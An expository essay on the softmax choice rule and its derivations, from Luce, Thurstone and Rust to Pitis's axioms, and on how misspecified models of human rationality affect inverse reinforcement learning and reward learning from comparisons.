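Psychologists and economists use the softmax rule to describe behaviour, and they reached it without Jaynes's argument. If their description is accurate, a learner can rely on it whether or not maximum entropy is sound as logic. It is easy to believe the rule's basic claim that people usually take the better option and make large mistakes less often than small ones. Under the rule with β = 1, someone takes the worse of two routes on 27% of days if that route is worth 1 less than the other, and on 5% of days if it is worth 3 less. Many formulas share this pattern, but several different accounts of how people choose lead to the exponential one, which is the case for using it.

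### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 from what he called the choice axiom. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, applies it to experiments in which a person chooses from every subset of a list of options. If P(i) is the probability of choosing option i from the full list, the probability of choosing it from a subset S must be

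P_S(i) = P(i) / Σ P(j)

where the sum runs over the options in S. Removing options therefore leaves the odds between the others unchanged, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the commuter's true probabilities are 10% for the town road, 20% for the mixed route and 70% for the motorway. If the motorway closes, the axiom predicts that she will take the town road on a third of her trips and the mixed route on two thirds.

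Every positive number is the exponential of some number, so we can write P(i) = exp(u(i)). The formula then becomes exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j)), which is the softmax rule with β = 1 and u as the value.

So far this is partly a relabelling, because u comes from the choices themselves. The exponential form has more content when value has a measure of its own, such as minutes or money. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the difference d in their values, through an increasing function ψ(d). With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so

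ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). The assumption about differences is strong. If value is measured in minutes, saving 5 minutes must affect the odds as much on a two-hour drive as on a 20-minute one.

According to Decision Science News, Luce meant the axiom as a simple theory with many surprising consequences, so that a failed prediction would often show which part needed more work. He did not present it as the correct theory of choice.

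### Noisy or hidden values

Luce's axiom gives no reason why choices should be random. In an older theory, published by Louis Thurstone in 1927, each option produces an impression equal to a fixed value plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the strongest impression. Thurstone assumed the noise was normally distributed. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley later showed that his theory reproduces Luce's rule if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, meaning it is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

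Yellott's proof treats the choice as a race between random events. If Y is an exponential waiting time with rate 1, the standard model for the wait until a random event, then −log Y has a Gumbel distribution. Let option i have the value log v(i), with Gumbel noise −log Yᵢ added to it. The option with the largest sum, log v(i) − log Yᵢ, is also the one with the shortest waiting time Yᵢ/v(i), which is the wait for an event that occurs at rate v(i). Event i happens first with probability equal to its share of the total rate, v(i) / Σ v(j), which is Luce's formula.

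For choices between two options, the shape of the noise distribution hardly matters. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, Gumbel noise predicts that she chooses A over C 88% of the time, and normal noise predicts 89%. Yellott proved that with three or more options, only Gumbel noise is equivalent to Luce's axiom, provided the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option.

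Other kinds of noise can change the odds between two options when a third is added. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an example in which option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal chance, option b is worth 0 or 4 with equal chance, and option c is always worth 3. Someone who takes whichever option is worth most each time chooses a over b with odds of 3 to 1 when c is absent. When c is present, they choose a half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each, so the odds of a over b fall to 2 to 1.

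In the economist Daniel McFadden's random utility models of the 1970s, the noise is instead a part of the reward that the person knows and the researcher doesn't. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to cars that 272 roadside sensors detected in Fortaleza, Brazil. They assume that each driver picks the best route, taking into account features that the sensors don't record, rather than choosing roads by chance. They argue that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of their model. But drivers who did choose partly by chance could produce the same data.

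### Rust's model of repeated decisions

John Rust extended McFadden's model to sequences of decisions in a 1987 study of bus-engine replacement. The reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), and the person learns the hidden part ε(a) just before choosing. In Rawat and Rust's account, the hidden parts are independent Gumbel variables with scale σ and mean zero. They are drawn afresh at every step and don't affect the next state. The person maximises ordinary discounted reward and has no preference for randomness.

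When she looks ahead to a future state, she doesn't yet know the hidden rewards she will find there. The state is therefore worth the expected value of the best option in it, for which Gumbel noise gives an exact formula:

E[max (Q(s, a) + ε(a))] = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Using this as the value of the next state turns the ordinary Bellman equation into the soft Bellman equation, with σ = 1/β.

The entropy bonus is then the average hidden reward of the chosen actions. For example, if two routes are worth 1 and 0 and σ = 1, the hidden reward averages 0.313 when the driver takes the better route and 1.313 when she takes the worse one. The second average is higher because she takes the worse route only when its hidden reward exceeds the other's by at least 1. She takes the better route 73% of the time and the worse one 27%, so the overall average is 0.582, which is the entropy of her choices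 in nats. Her total reward averages 1.313 whichever route she takes, so her apparent mistakes don't lower it on average.

Rawat and Rust call both the Gumbel assumption and the assumption of fresh draws restrictive, and say they are made largely for computational convenience. Normal noise does not give such exact formulas. Fresh draws rule out any hidden reason that lasts, such as the commuter driving a neighbour to hospital in town for a fortnight. Rust's derivation shows that a fully rational person could produce softmax behaviour, but its conditions were not based on observations of people.

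### The cost of deliberation

People may also choose imprecisely because precision takes effort. Suppose a person starts with habits q(a) and pays 1/β for every nat of relative entropy between her choice probabilities and those habits. She maximises

Σ p(a) v(a) − (1/β) D(p‖q)

and the same calculation as for the loaded die gives

p(a) ∝ q(a) exp(β v(a))

In 2013, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun based a theory of bounded rationality on a penalty of this kind. It gives the plain softmax rule only if the habits favour no option. Suppose the commuter has taken the town road on 80% of her trips and the motorway on 20%, and the motorway is now worth 1 more to her than the town road. With β = 1, she takes the motorway on only 40% of trips. An observer who ignores her habits will conclude that she prefers the town road.

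Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay (2015) instead attached the cost to learning what the options are worth. In their model, a person first decides how much to learn, at a cost measured by entropy, and then chooses. Under the best plan for learning, the choice probabilities again have the softmax form. Rawat and Rust point out that this is a model of a single decision. A model of repeated decisions would also have to track how the person's beliefs change with experience.

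But entropy costs do not always lead to Luce's axiom. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) model a person who weighs the value of the options against an entropy-based cost of reducing randomness. They link the resulting behaviour to normalisation, a computation neuroscientists have found in how the brain represents value. Their axioms for this behaviour include a relaxed version of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

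Many derivations lead to the softmax form, and Pitis takes this as evidence that the form is structurally important. It is weaker evidence that people choose this way, because some of the derivations rest on the same assumption stated differently, as Yellott showed for Luce's axiom and Gumbel noise. An experiment in which adding an option changed the odds between two others would therefore be evidence against both.

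### An axiomatic case for agents

Pitis's own derivation addresses a conflict between the entropy bonus and expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes. A lottery with a 73.1% chance of a route worth 1 and a 26.9% chance of a route worth 0 should be worth 0.731, but the soft Bellman equation gives it a value of 1.313.

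Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. The averaging rule applies to randomness that the environment imposes on the agent, such as the odds of a jam. Where the agent itself chooses, Pitis requires four other conditions:

- Policy independence: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values.
- Value independence: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action became unavailable.
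- Policy monotonicity: a better action has a higher probability.
- Value monotonicity: improving an action never makes the choice as a whole less valuable.

If there are at least three actions, these conditions lead to the softmax policy, the entropy bonus and the soft Bellman equation. Policy independence and monotonicity give the softmax policy by the argument about multiplying odds. To find the bonus, let f(p) be the value the agent loses when it loses an action of probability p. Adding three actions to a menu one at a time must give the same total value in any order. Pitis proves that, together with the softmax policy, this requires

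f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p)

A menu of two actions is worth the value of the first plus whatever the second adds:

V = Q₁ − (1/β) log(1 − π₂) = Q₁ − (1/β) log π₁

Replacing π₁ with its softmax formula gives V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), as in the soft Bellman equation. For the routes worth 1 and 0, losing the better one lowers V by 1.313 and losing the worse one lowers it by 0.313. Putting these losses into 1 − exp(−loss) recovers the probabilities of 73% and 27%.

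The result depends mostly on value independence, which Pitis describes as a strong assumption that appears to be new. This assumption rules out plain averaging. If several actions are equally good, an agent that averages loses nothing when one is removed, whether that action had a probability of one half in a menu of two or one third in a menu of three, so the same loss corresponds to different probabilities. An agent that always takes the best action satisfies value independence except in ties, but it violates policy monotonicity because it gives a poor action and a terrible one the same probability, zero.

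Pitis treats the choice between the ordinary and the soft Bellman equation as a question of whether an agent should value its own ability to choose. The axioms give no reason why it should. With β = 1, they make a second, equally good road worth an extra 0.693, though the commuter may not care about having it. Luce wanted to model human choice, but Pitis offers the conditions as guidance for designing agents, so the theorem is not evidence that people follow the rule.

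### Reward scale and β

Choices reveal only β times the scale of the reward (see the first section), and no set of axioms can separate the two.

This means that assuming the wrong β is harmless if the error stays constant, because it only rescales the inferred losses. Suppose the commuter loses 0.1 for every minute of driving and 0.05 for every motorway mile, and her β is 2. An observer who assumes that β is 1 will infer losses of 0.2 and 0.1. Both are double the true values, but they still rank every route correctly, and the observer still concludes that she would drive two extra motorway miles to save a minute.

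The mistake matters if β varies. Suppose she is alert in the morning, with a β of 2, and tired in the evening, with a β of 0.5. If one route is worth 1 more than another at both times, she takes it on 88% of mornings and 62% of evenings. An observer who assumes a β of 1 throughout will infer that the route is worth 2 more in the morning and 0.5 more in the evening, so her preference for it will seem four times as strong in the morning.

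### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

To infer goals from behaviour, researchers needed the probability of each action under each possible goal, which the softmax rule provides. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used it for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their method starts with prior probabilities for different reward functions and updates them using the softmax probability of each observed action, calculated from the ordinary optimal values. This produces a distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate.

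In cognitive science, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2009) used a similar calculation, called inverse planning, to explain how people guess the goal of a moving figure in a simple animation. Their experiments tested a theory of how people interpret other people's actions. People might expect others to choose by something like the softmax rule without doing so themselves.

Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan (2020) extended the rule to many kinds of human feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and translate every option into something the robot might do. In their model, the person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected reward). For a demonstration, the options are all the paths she could have taken. For a comparison, they are the two paths she is shown. If she corrects a robot by pushing its arm, they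 are all the pushes she could have given, along with not pushing at all.

A learner can then combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying probabilities. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to the motorway being worth 1 more or 1 less than each of the other routes. The commuter drives on the motorway when all three routes are open (a demonstration), picks it over the town road in a survey (a comparison), and redirects her self-driving car to it from the mixed route (a correction). The learner treats the correction as a choice between the motorway and the mixed route. With β = 1, the demonstration is 3.7 times as probable if the motorway is worth more than if it is worth less, and the comparison and the correction are each 2.7 times as probable. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, so the probability that she values the motorway more rises from 50% to about 96%.

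This calculation assumes that all three kinds of feedback share the same β. If she answers surveys carelessly, the learner will give her answer too much weight, and changing the units will not correct the error. The result also depends on which options the learner assumes she had.

Comparisons are also central to training language models on human preferences. People read two responses and mark the better one, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score r, assuming that

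P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952, and it is the softmax rule for two options. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for relative entropy from the original version. The ideal result has the same formula as choice with habits, where q is the original model's probabilities. Pitis notes that only the ratio of the reward scale to the penalty's size matters, so tuning both is redundant.

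Pitis points out that when there are only two options, any increasing function of the difference in scores satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that condition alone does not justify the exponential form here. Comparisons that share responses can still test the softmax formula, but its predictions are so close to those of a model with normally distributed noise that telling the two apart would take thousands of comparisons.

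### Tests on people

Luce concluded that a reliable test of his axiom would require very large samples. Suppose that closing the motorway changes the commuter's split between the town road and the mixed route from 33:67 to 40:60. An observer would need about 800 trips on those two routes before the closure and 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. She takes those routes on only three trips in ten while the motorway is open, so the observer would have to record about 2,700 trips to collect the first 800.

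Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, explain that the classical characterisations require data on every possible set of options or on every pair, and that real datasets typically have neither. They derive a characterisation that applies to any collection of sets and allows for options that people never choose.

*Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978) reports a laboratory experiment whose results went against Luce's model. Undergraduates sorted eight sounds into eight categories of loudness, both with neutral payoffs and with payoffs that favoured some responses. Luce's model departed substantially from their judgements, especially when the payoffs were biased, while a Thurstone model with logistic noise showed no significant departures. The experiment had only two participants and tested perception,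 not preference. It also did not count against the S-shaped curve that the softmax rule gives for two options, since the Thurstone model used the same curve.

Research on memory offers little reason to prefer the softmax rule to its main rival, signal detection theory, in which a person picks the strongest of several noisy impressions. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* attributes researchers' choice between the two more to the traditions of their fields than to theory or evidence. The Pittsburgh taxi study doesn't settle the matter either, because it compared the log-probabilities of two softmax models.

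Evidence on preferences is less favourable to the softmax rule. The rule gives each option a single value and makes the higher-valued option more likely to be chosen, so it implies weak stochastic transitivity: someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must choose A over C at least half the time. No value of β can reproduce a violation of this principle. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews several decades of research on how people violate consistency principles, from perfect consistency down to this much weaker one, and concludes that many of the violations are connected and systematic.

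## The case that people err systematically

Under the softmax rule, each decision is an independent random draw, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Critics object that people's mistakes have causes, such as a false belief or a temptation, and that the same cause produces the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose that an evening without a cigarette is worth 1 more to her than an evening with one, and that β is 1. The rule then gives her a 27% chance of smoking on any one evening, but only about 2 chances in a million of smoking on ten evenings in a row. A learner that assumes this rule and sees her smoke on ten evenings will conclude that she prefers to smoke, and will become more confident with each further evening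 she smokes.

### Some common errors

False beliefs can look like unusual tastes. The commuter's motorway trip takes 26 minutes on average and the mixed route takes 28. Suppose she wrongly believes the motorway jams on half of all mornings and so expects it to take 35 minutes. If each minute lowers her reward by 0.1 and β is 1, she will take the mixed route about twice as often as the motorway. A learner that assumes she knows the true odds can explain this only by a dislike of motorways equal to 9 extra minutes of driving. It would then keep her off the motorway even with data showing that the road was clear, because the 20-minute trip plus the 9-minute penalty is longer than the 28-minute mixed route.

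People also change their minds as a reward gets closer. Standard models discount exponentially, giving a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), fits people's behaviour better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefits afterwards 30. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

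Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. An exponential discounter who disliked paying would not buy a membership she was going to waste. A softmax learner must therefore treat either buying the membership or not using it as a slip, or infer that the buyer enjoys paying.

Someone who plans only one step beyond the current one makes a different mistake. She counts the fee and the exercise, a total of −17, but not the benefits, so she never joins. A learner that assumes she looks further ahead will infer that she cares little about being fit.

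Most methods also assume a risk-neutral demonstrator, although people often are not, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a pair of problems from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second problem divides both chances by four, so no values for the two prizes can make expected value favour both majority choices. A softmax chooser would take the option with the higher expected value more than half the time, so no β can produce this pattern.

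Even irrelevant numbers can affect choices, which is called anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods.

### A walk past a doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues built a model of a person who gives in to temptation and tested it on an imaginary character, Alice, who is looking for lunch. The distances here are illustrative. The nearest doughnut shop is 2 steps away. A vegetarian café is 5 steps away in another direction, and the shortest route to it passes another branch of the doughnut shop after 3 steps. Alice sets off for the café but goes into the branch on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to the nearer branch.

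A softmax learner has to infer which of her choices was the mistake. Suppose her preferred meal is worth 2 more than the other, each step reduces her reward by 0.1, and β is 1. If she prefers doughnuts, her mistake was passing up the nearer branch, which added one step. That choice has a probability of 48% and going in at the other branch has a probability of 90%, so the whole walk has a probability of 43%. If she prefers the café, setting off towards it has a probability of 85%, but stopping at the doughnut shop reduces her reward by 1.8 and has a probability of only 14%, so the whole walk has a probability of 12%. A learner that started with even odds now assigns a 78% probability to her preferring doughnuts.

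A learner that allows for temptation can interpret the walk differently. Suppose the doughnut is worth 10 and the café meal 24, and Alice discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop has a discounted value of 10/3 ≈ 3.3 and the café 24/6 = 4, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of the other branch, a doughnut is worth 10, while the café, still 2 steps away, is worth 24/3 = 8, so she goes in.

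Any café value between 20 and 30 would produce the same walk. Below 20 she would have gone to the nearer branch, and above 30 she would have resisted. On this reading, she values the café meal two to three times as much as the doughnut.

Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she does not foresee her change of mind. Another character, Beth, has similar preferences but foresees that she would give in to temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. If the detour makes the trip 6 steps long, the café is worth 24/7 = 3.4 to her at the start, slightly more than the nearer doughnut shop. A learner without a model of temptation would have to treat the detour as an error or infer that she likes walking.

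Their model still uses the softmax rule for leftover noise, and infers values, beliefs and the degree of discounting together. A single walk has several possible explanations. Alice may not have known about the nearer branch, or she may prefer the doughnuts at the other one. When Evans and colleagues did not say what Alice knew or liked, these explanations ranked above temptation both in their model and in the ratings of 31 participants. Temptation explains the walk only if her values fall within a narrow range.

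In a further test, the character ate doughnuts at two lunches and went to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% (plus or minus 7 points) said she preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 participants gave temptation their highest ratings, but they had already seen the character choose the café on earlier trips. These experiments show that people find the model's explanations natural, but they can't show that the explanations are true, because the character was imaginary.

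The model also assumes that Alice's real preference is the one she would have without discounting. Someone else could argue that her real preference was the one she had at the door of the doughnut shop, when she wanted the doughnut, and that her earlier plan was the mistake.

### A reward and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether behaviour alone could settle such disagreements. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all her reasoning and biases and turns R into her policy, p(R). Even if an observer knows her exact policy in every state, any reward function fits it, because one possible planner ignores the reward and returns the observed policy.

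Suppose the commuter takes the motorway every day. Three simple explanations are:

- She has a reward of 1 for doing what she does and zero for anything else, and always picks the action with the highest reward.
- She has a reward of −1 for doing what she does and zero for anything else, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.
- She has no reward at all and follows a fixed habit.

All three explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. Watching her in other environments can resolve other kinds of ambiguity, but not this one, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does there.

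A robot that acts on the wrong explanation may do her great harm. For any reward function R and any policy the robot might follow, the policy's shortfall from the best policy under R, plus its shortfall under −R, equals the difference between the best and worst policies under R. At least one of the shortfalls must therefore be half that difference or more. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, to show that without assumptions about her planner, every policy risks at least half of the greatest possible loss.

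### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They show that preferring explanations with short programs does not single out the intended one.

If a planner and reward fit the commuter, a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward recovers her policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions also turn the policy into each of the three explanations listed above, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. Another short instruction reverses the sign of any reward and makes the planner reverse it back. The theory that the commuter wants the opposite of what she really wants, and reverses it when she plans, is therefore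 about as simple as the true theory.

Suppose that her policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and that these instructions add at most 20 bits. Then every pair that fits takes at least 980 bits, and the fixed habit takes at most 1,020. If the intended explanation takes 1,100 bits because it must also specify her biases, a learner that halves the prior probability for each extra bit will favour the habit by a factor of at least 2⁸⁰.

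The proof assumes a programming language that can express these instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language the intended explanation could have the shortest code of all. They argue, but do not prove, that the intended explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of anchoring, for instance, would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it shows that a robot can't determine from simplicity alone whether to help the commuter or thwart her.

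### Assumptions, other evidence and ordinary practice

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Even a weak assumption can rule out a great deal. For example, a learner that uses the softmax rule with a positive β cannot conclude that the commuter systematically acts against her own goals.

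Restricting what a person might want also helps. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers preferences that consist of a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. It gives conditions under which an observer can identify an imperfect decision-maker's exact trade-off from a series of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Suppose the commuter checks a traffic forecast and leaves early whenever the chance of a jam exceeds 10%. If she is weighing the two mistakes correctly, being late must be nine times as bad for her as leaving early unnecessarily. If the forecast were always certain, she would leave early exactly when there was a jam, whatever her trade-off, and the observer would learn nothing about it. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the observer here starts with far more knowledge about the form of the preferences.

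Evidence about the decision-maker's internal reasoning could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls when her opponent bets confidently. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer who could read her reasoning step by step would know which goal she had. But to read it in a human brain, the observer would still need assumptions about which brain states represent the cards and which represent the opponent's manner.

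It is easier to ask the demonstrator what she values, but her answer is also behaviour and may be mistaken or dishonest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

The theorem describes an observer who assumes nothing about people, but every practical system assumes something. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods can work well on many well-specified problems. A learner that only has to imitate the commuter doesn't need to choose between the explanations, since they all predict the same actions. But a robot that tries to do better than the commuter must decide which of her actions were mistakes. To decide that, it may be enough to assume that she wants to arrive quickly and safely. For the smoker, any assumption strong enough to give an answer includes a judgment about whether she really wants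 to quit.

### How wrong can the model be?

Since some assumption is unavoidable, it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study this for learners with unlimited data. Such a learner finds a reward that would produce the observed policy if its model of the person were correct. Skalse and Abate ask whether this reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order, which is a stronger requirement.

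Their results for the softmax rule apply to the version that uses ordinary optimal values. The learned reward has the right optimal policies as long as, in every state, the person gives every action a nonzero probability and the best actions the highest probability. It ranks all policies correctly only if the model's sole error is the value of β.

Suppose three routes are worth 0, −1 and −3, and the commuter takes the best one on 60% of trips and each of the others on 20%. A softmax learner with β = 1 infers that the other two are each worse than the best by log 3, or about 1.10. It will recommend the best route, but if that route closes, its estimates won't show which of the other two she would prefer.

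| How the person differs from the softmax model | Right optimal policies guaranteed? | Right ranking of all policies guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| A different β, the same in every state | Yes | Yes |
| A β that varies between states | Yes | No |
| Another rule that makes the best actions the most probable | Yes | No |
| A bias that makes a worse action the most probable | No | No |
| A different discount factor | No | No |
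| Different odds for the results of actions | No | No |

The commuter's tiredness in the evening therefore does limited harm to the inference. Alice's behaviour does more harm, because at the door of the doughnut shop she is most likely to choose the option she values less. The same applies to a commuter who avoids the motorway because of a false belief about jams.

The causal-entropy model is guaranteed to rank policies correctly only if its sole error is the weight on entropy, which plays the role of β. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no such guarantee if people depart from optimality in any way. This favours softmax over perfect optimality, but mainly when people still choose the best action most often despite their errors.

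### Wrong discount factors and wrong odds

Assuming the wrong discount factor does harm because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose the commuter can drive straight to work for a reward of zero or stop at a shop, with one reward for driving to the shop and another for driving on to work. Her discount factor is 0.95, and her choices show that the detour is worth −4 to her. A learner that assumes 0.9 can explain this with rewards of −4 and zero for the two parts of the detour. Rewards of −94 and 100 fit equally well, because −94 + 0.9 × 100 = −4. But with her real discount factor, those rewards would make the detour worth −94 + 0.95 × 100 = 1, and a robot would take her to the shop. Even if the error in the discount factor were smaller, larger rewards could lead to the same mistake.

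*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in the discount factor can produce a large error in the inferred reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in their first paper. It measures the distance between reward functions from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking), with two roughly unrelated reward functions about 0.5 apart. It proves that under any error in the discount factor, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. This holds for optimal, softmax and causal-entropy models in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

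They prove the same for errors in the dynamics and illustrate it with an agent on a grid. Suppose a learner believes that an agent moving right is equally likely to land straight to the right, up and right, or down and right. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal, so the learner can't tell these rewards apart. If the agent always moves straight, the first reward encourages moving right and the second discourages it.

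Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. With β = 1, a driver whose two routes differ in value by 0.01 takes the better one 50.25% of the time. An observer would need about 150,000 trips to establish at the 5% significance level which route she prefers. Skalse and Abate prove that when the observed policy may be slightly wrong, softmax and causal-entropy models cannot guarantee any distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards. Their distance ignores the overall size of the rewards, however, so a reversal counts equally whether the driver hardly cares or cares a great deal.

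These are worst-case results, so one pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Few people would have a reward of −94 for driving to a shop and 100 for driving away from it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner may avoid such cases by considering only plausible rewards, provided the true reward is among them. They note that in the extreme case, where only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because it no longer affects which policies are optimal.

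Two errors can also cancel. A robot that plans with the wrong discount factor of 0.9 and the rewards of −94 and 100 still values the detour at −4, and correctly avoids it. The errors stop cancelling when someone corrects the discount factor but keeps the rewards.

Even modelling the bias correctly does not always solve the problem. Skalse and Abate show that observing someone who discounts non-exponentially generally reveals too little about the reward to identify the optimal policy.

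### Are preferences the right target?

All these arguments assume that a reward function is worth finding. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences don't adequately describe what people value, partly because some values may have no common scale. Suppose the commuter is torn between a job near her parents and a more interesting one far away, and a small pay rise at either would not decide it for her. A softmax learner that predicts she will choose each with a probability of 50% must assign them equal value. It then predicts that a pay rise worth 1 at either job would raise her probability of choosing that job to 73%. If she remains as torn as before, the learner was wrong to treat the jobs as equal in value, and a better estimate of β will not correct the error.

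Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by the people affected. A defender of reward inference can reply that such standards leave many details open. A driver's professional duties do not determine whether a particular passenger would rather save five minutes or avoid a railway crossing, and her past choices are useful evidence of which she prefers. People who negotiate standards also have to know what matters to them. The objection is therefore weaker for route planning than for the smoker, whose choices conflict with her wishes. A standard might require an assistant to help her quit if she asks, without first deciding which is her true preference.

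## Do measured averages justify the rule, and does it agree with Bayes?

The maximum-entropy calculation starts from a known average. An observer who has recorded ten of the commuter's trips knows that those trips averaged 8 motorway miles, but not what she would average over a thousand. The model is nevertheless fitted as if 8 miles were her long-run average.

### From a sample to a constraint

The maximum entropy principle selects a distribution once the constraints are given, but experiments supply data, which researchers must first turn into constraints. The usual rule sets the expected value of each chosen quantity equal to its sample average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argued that this rule is separate from the principle and needs its own defence. Other rules are possible, and they can lead to very different probabilities.

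The ten trips were one by the town road, two by the mixed route and seven by the motorway. Maximum entropy gives three different distributions for these trips, depending on the constraints the observer chooses. The usual rule gives the routes 8%, 24% and 68%. If he requires only that the expected mileage lie between 7 and 9, he gets 15%, 29% and 55%. If he matches both the average mileage and the average squared mileage, which is 75, he gets 10%, 20% and 70%, the exact proportions in his record.

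Jaynes defended the usual rule with a maximum-likelihood argument. Among distributions of the exponential form, the one that makes the observed trips most probable has the same average as the sample. Uffink finds this defence unsatisfactory, and Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, identifies two gaps in it. Jaynes's argument assumes that motorway miles are the relevant quantity. An observer with a full record could equally calculate the average square or cube of the mileage, or of any other function of it. Caticha concludes that the method cannot work from data alone, and that the observer must already know which quantity matters.

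The argument also leaves out the observer's prior probabilities for the multiplier λ. If P(λ) is their density, the most probable λ after n trips satisfies

expected average = sample average + (1/n) × d log P(λ)/dλ

With a normal prior that has mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, the fitted average is 7.57 miles after ten trips and 7.95 after a hundred. The usual rule is therefore a good approximation when the sample is large and the measured quantity is relevant, but it does not follow from the maximum-entropy principle.

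The worst-case argument has the same gap, because its guarantee assumes that the constraint is true. The constraint rule is less necessary when the softmax rule is meant to describe human choice. A psychologist who proposes that drivers choose by the softmax rule can fit it by maximum likelihood, and the averages then match as a by-product. But she has to show that drivers do choose this way.

### Are the axioms stronger than consistency?

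Uffink had already questioned the axiomatic defence in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995). He argued that the proofs that only maximum entropy is consistent are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He showed that without the strong reading of system independence, the requirements also permit maximising a Rényi entropy,

H_η(p) = log(Σ p(x)^η) / (1 − η)

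where η is a positive number other than 1. As η approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. The Rényi entropy of two independent systems is the sum of their separate entropies. An observer who knows that two commuters choose independently therefore gets the same answer whether he analyses them together or apart. With η = 2 and an average of 8 miles, he gives the three routes 3%, 33% and 63%, which rise in a straight line instead of exponentially.

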